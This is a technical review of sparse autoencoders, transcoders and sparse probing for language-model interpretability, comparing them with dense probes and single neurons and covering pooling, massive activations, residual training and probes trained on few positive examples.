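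$$z=\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-c)+b)\big),\qquad \hat x=c+Dz$$

where $b$ and $c$ are constant vectors. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ computes a linear readout of the whole activation vector. ReLU removes the negative readouts, and TopK keeps only a fixed number of the largest, such as 64, and sets the rest to zero. Each column of *D* is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat x$. Training adjusts the weights to bring $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, describe another version, which adds an L1 penalty on the latents to the training loss instead of fixing how many are active.

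The earlier example of three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart, shows why this can work. Suppose an SAE uses those directions as both the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the columns of *D*, with no constants and no TopK step. When only the first feature is present, the readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0. Each feature gets its own latent, which no rotation of the two coordinates could achieve. But reconstruction is worse when features occur together. With the first two present, the latents are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the reconstruction is half as long as the original vector.

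To fit a k-sparse probe, a researcher runs the labelled examples through the model and the SAE, selects *k* latents (usually by mean difference), and trains a logistic regression on them. This *k* is separate from the number of latents TopK keeps. Each latent can depend on every coordinate of $x$, so a 1-sparse probe on latents may be a dense readout of the model's own coordinates followed by a threshold. The probe narrows the search to one direction, but not to a few neurons or residual dimensions.

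### Finding a feature and scoring an SAE

Researchers can use these probes to find a feature by checking what else activates the selected latents. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a flaw this way in a dataset for distinguishing ChatGPT's text from human text. One latent separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. An ordinary dense probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on other text, so the SAE wasn't essential for finding the flaw.

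Which latents an SAE learns depends partly on chance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs trained with different random seeds, and usually only about half to two thirds of the latents in one had a close match in another. It is therefore worth checking whether a selected latent also appears in a second SAE.

The same kind of probe can also measure the quality of an SAE. SAEBench, a benchmark suite by Karvonen and colleagues, includes a test of how well an SAE's best few latents predict known properties, such as the language of a parliamentary speech or the topic of a news article. If the SAE gives each concept its own latent, a probe on the single best latent should do well. The researcher keeps the properties and *k* fixed and compares SAEs, rather than searching one SAE for a property.

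A low score doesn't necessarily mean the SAE missed the concept. Gupte and colleagues describe a problem called feature absorption. For example, a latent for Asia may stay inactive on text about India because a separate latent for India already covers it. A 1-sparse probe for Asia would miss the examples about India, while a probe using both latents would catch them.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

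Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes on SAE latents predict better than probes on the original activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, basketball players and happy tweets. The main experiments used the activations at the last token of each text, after layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-9B. The SAEs had between 16,000 and one million latents, and the probes used 16 or 128 of them.

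Five baseline methods used the full activation vector: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, a nearest-neighbour classifier, an ensemble of decision trees and a small neural network. For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the SAE probes added. The difference in test AUC measures what a researcher would gain from having SAE probes as an option.

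With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more in harder conditions, where a good set of candidate features might stop a probe from overfitting. They tested four:

| Condition | What they changed | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
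| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels corrupted | No meaningful gain |
| Shifted inputs | Test texts translated or otherwise altered, in 8 tasks | Often worse |

The last two conditions make validation data a poor predictor of test performance, so for these they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

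An SAE probe can fail on shifted inputs when its latent represents something narrower than the label. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French. The latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all, which the English dataset could not have shown.

The SAE probes improved when they could use more latents, or when the SAE kept more latents active on each token. The total number of latents in the SAE made little difference. In a separate test of eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

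These results are strong evidence against using SAE probes as a routine way to improve a detector, but weaker evidence about whether SAEs find the model's features. A dense probe can use the whole activation vector, including what the SAE fails to reconstruct, so it could predict better even if every latent matched a real feature. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect set of features might give only a mild advantage.

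### Pooling over tokens and using every latent

Bricken and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic earlier reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, that work used a single dataset and took each latent's highest value over all the tokens in a text instead of its value at the last token. Using the highest value could help when the evidence for a property appears early in the text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* likewise reports that probes on 20 latents were 8 to 18 percentage points more accurate when they used each latent's average over tokens instead of its value at the last token.

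Bricken and colleagues also took the highest value of each residual dimension for their baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues object that this handicaps the baseline. A maximum depends on the choice of axes, and a residual dimension is unlikely to have a meaning that its highest value would capture. They replaced it with a probe that learns which tokens to use:

$$\sum_t a_t\,(v\cdot x_t),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{q\cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q\cdot x_s}}$$

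Here $x_t$ is the activation vector at token *t*, the learned vector *q* sets each token's weight, and the learned vector *v* reads the property from $x_t$. The table shows how often SAE probes outperformed the baselines.

| SAE probes | Baselines | SAE probes win |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either, chosen by validation | Last token or learned weighting, chosen by validation | 8.7% |

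Pooling helps SAE probes, but more than half of the apparent advantage disappears when the baseline can also use every token. The percentages would fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper reports 60. Either way, the comparison depends on a small number of wins.

Gallifant and colleagues (2025) used pooling, recorded only whether each latent was active, and let the probe use all the latents. Their SAE probes beat the baselines on datasets related to AI safety. Kantamneni and colleagues reply that those baselines used only one token, and that recording latents as active or inactive didn't significantly help in their own tests. A probe that uses every latent is also not sparse, so its success wouldn't help locate a feature.

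### Neurons against transcoder latents

These comparisons all set learned latents against dense probes. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead compared learned latents with single neurons on the same 113 tasks. Their latents came from transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP block.

The models in this comparison have gated MLPs, in which each neuron's activation is the product of two readouts, one passed through a nonlinearity. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign tends to indicate a different direction in the input. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treated every neuron as two coordinates, one for each sign. They selected neurons and latents by mean difference and recorded the AUC at the best layer for each task. Five of their nine comparisons appear here.

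| Model | Coordinates | *k* = 1 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons | 0.883 | 0.908 | 0.925 |
| | Transcoder | 0.843 | 0.888 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.877 | 0.899 | 0.919 |
| | Transcoder | 0.849 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Neurons | 0.876 | 0.902 | 0.921 |
| | Transcoder | 0.829 | 0.877 | 0.900 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Neurons | 0.872 | 0.897 | 0.913 |
| | Transcoder | 0.802 | 0.854 | 0.882 |
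| Llama 3.2 1B | Neurons | 0.861 | 0.888 | 0.906 |
| | Transcoder | 0.817 | 0.863 | 0.887 |

Neurons scored higher in all nine comparisons at every *k*, although the gap narrowed as *k* grew. Another set of scores in the paper, for *k* = 1 only, is lower but also favours neurons, by 0.011 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.071 in Gemma 2 2B. All of these figures are somewhat optimistic because the best layer was chosen by its test score. One might expect lucky selection to help the transcoders more, since the one for Gemma 3 4B has about 262,000 latents per layer to choose from, compared with only 20,480 split neurons.

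AUC may favour neurons because a latent is zero on most text. Suppose a latent is active on 60% of the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Its AUC is only 0.8, because the other 40% of positives tie with the negatives and each tie counts as half. A neuron whose values are normally distributed, with a mean 1.2 standard deviations higher on positive examples, also has an AUC of 0.8. But the neuron would give many false alarms, while the latent would give none because it detects something narrower than the label.

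The transcoders did better than neurons at detecting two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski then checked, for their 1,500 phrases, whether the text that most strongly activated each selected coordinate contained the phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the transcoder latents and none of the neurons. A probing score alone can't show how specifically a coordinate responds to a concept. In Qwen 3 4B, two transcoders had similar AUCs, but the top-activating text contained the phrase for 21.7% of the latents selected from one and 2.6% of those selected from the other.

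Shabalin and Piotrowski also argue that many transcoder latents are copies of neurons. They call a latent a *neuron feature* if its read and write directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. About two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 8.9% of one transcoder's latents but 63.8% of its activations. Their share of activations ranged from 38% to 83% across the transcoders examined, but was much lower in early layers.

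The other latents seem to depend more on the transcoder's training than on the model. Most of the latents that reappeared with a different random seed were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured how the outputs of the transcoder and the MLP respond to a small change in input. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the two responses was about 0.3. It stayed the same when the transcoder included only the neuron features, but fell to about 0.05 when it included only the other latents.

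The other latents can still be useful. In one example, Gemma 3 4B represented "red" with three polysemantic neurons, and the transcoder combined two to four neurons at a time into latents with a clearer meaning. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents the features that such latents describe.

### Massive activations

Outlier dimensions in the residual stream can distort some measures of an SAE's quality. In the middle layers of the ten models studied in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the first principal component accounts for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. If it accounts for 99% and an SAE reconstructs it perfectly but misses 30% of the remaining variance, the SAE still explains 99.7% of the total. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the paper's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

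Sparse probing is much less affected. The paper trained a second set of SAEs on activations without the first principal component, which it added back after reconstruction. It then trained probes on both sets for four tasks: the sentiment of film reviews, the sentiment of product reviews, the topic of news articles and the emotion in short messages. The table gives the range of average accuracy across eight models, with activations averaged over tokens.

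| What the probe could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full activation vector | 79.2% to 86.4% |
| Full vector without the first principal component | 79.2% to 86.6% |
| First principal component alone | 38.2% to 39.8% |
| 20 random latents from the ordinary SAE | 45.5% to 48.3% |
| 20 selected latents from the ordinary SAE | 73.7% to 80.5% |
| 20 selected latents from the SAE trained without the component | 74.2% to 80.8% |

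Guessing would be right about 35% of the time on average, so the first principal component contains very little information about these properties, and removing it does not reduce a dense probe's accuracy. Within each model, the two kinds of SAE differed by less than one percentage point on average, and by at most about three points on a single task. Probes did far worse with random latents than with selected ones.

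### Training on what earlier layers do not explain

A different change to the training data had a larger effect on probing scores. The residual stream carries information forward, so SAEs trained separately on several layers may all learn the same features. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, avoided this by first predicting a later layer's activation $h_{\text{later}}$ linearly from an earlier one. They then trained the later SAE on the part that this failed to predict:

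$$r=h_{\text{later}}-(A\,h_{\text{earlier}}+c)$$

On SAEBench's probing tasks with seven layers of Gemma-2-9B, the new SAEs raised accuracy from 0.786 to 0.840 with the single best latent, from 0.817 to 0.859 with two latents, and from 0.865 to 0.901 with five. In Pythia-1.4B, the gain from probing five latents was largest when the SAE kept few latents active (from 0.849 to 0.879 with 40 active) and almost disappeared with 320 active.

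The new SAE needs activations from two layers because it subtracts a prediction based on the earlier one. A later block receives only the current stream and usually can't separate out the earlier activation to do the same subtraction. The probe may therefore benefit from a calculation that isn't available to the model, so the higher scores don't mean that the latents are closer to what the model reads.

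Poduval and colleagues also tested whether zeroing latents could remove an unwanted association from a classifier, such as a link between gender and profession, without harming performance on its main task. On Pythia-1.4B, the new SAEs scored lower on this test than ordinary SAEs in all eight comparisons, so latents that make a property easier to read can be less suitable for removing it.

### A handful of positive examples

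Researchers who want to monitor AI systems for rare misbehaviour may have thousands of ordinary examples but only a few positive ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tested small datasets and moderate imbalance separately. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes trained on few positives and many negatives. They trained 13 kinds of probe, including SAE probes with 1,024 latents, to detect spam using Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers using Llama-3.3-70B.

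With one to ten positive examples, using all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) instead of one per positive raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains fell to 0.000 and 0.007. When spam probes trained on emails were tested on text messages, the extra negatives raised the AUC by 0.012 with one to ten positives, but lowered the share of spam detected at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3.1 percentage points.

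The benefit is limited, probably because extra negatives reduce only part of the variance of the mean difference, which is the denominator of the F-statistic. With five examples of each class, this variance is 0.4*v*, where *v* is the coordinate's variance within each class. Increasing the negatives to 1,750 reduces it to about 0.2*v*, but more negatives cannot reduce it below 0.2*v* because the error in the positive average remains. With 100 positives, the variance is already so small that halving it matters little.

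Selecting latents is especially difficult with so few positive examples. The SAE for Gemma-2-9B has about 408 active latents on a typical token, so if a probe uses the last token of a single positive example, more than half of the 1,024 selected latents are likely to be inactive on that example. The selection includes them because they are active on some negative examples, so they describe ordinary email more than spam.

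Tyagi and Heimersheim also used a language model to write more spam examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUC of the best probes by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Adding many more harmed most probes, perhaps because they began to detect the language model's style, but SAE probes continued to improve.

### Why later blocks may not read a predictive latent

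A separate network computes the latents, so later blocks in the model never receive them. Those blocks might read the same feature from the residual stream, but showing that a latent predicts a concept doesn't show that they do. The same is true of other readouts.

The usual tests of whether a model uses a feature also apply to SAE latents, but ablating a latent has an additional problem. Researchers often replace an activation with the SAE's reconstruction, set one latent to zero and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes how this can make a latent look important when it isn't.

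Suppose the activation is (100, 0), where the first coordinate is the dominant direction, and the SAE reconstructs it from two latents that contribute (50, 5) and (50, −5). Their second coordinates cancel. Setting the first latent to zero leaves (50, −5), so the second coordinate is now −5 instead of 0. A later block may respond to that value and make the predictions worse, even if nothing in the model uses the feature that the latent is supposed to represent.

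The paper tested this in four models by removing only the part of each latent's contribution outside the dominant direction, which corresponds to the 5 in the example. This caused 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole latent. The latents that ranked highest by damage also mostly differed between training runs. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents.

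The same latents were poor at changing a specific behaviour. In Pythia-1.4B, the researchers chose five of the top 50 latents and copied their values from a sentence with a singular subject to one with a plural subject, or the reverse. This never made the model switch between "is" and "are" as intended. When they excluded latents aligned with the dominant direction before choosing the top 50, the edit worked in 31.9% of cases. An edit counted as a success only if the model's preference also stayed the same when the copied values came from a sentence in which a different noun had changed. A successful edit is better evidence that the model uses what a latent represents than a high probing score or a large loss after ablation, because it requires a specific change in the output.
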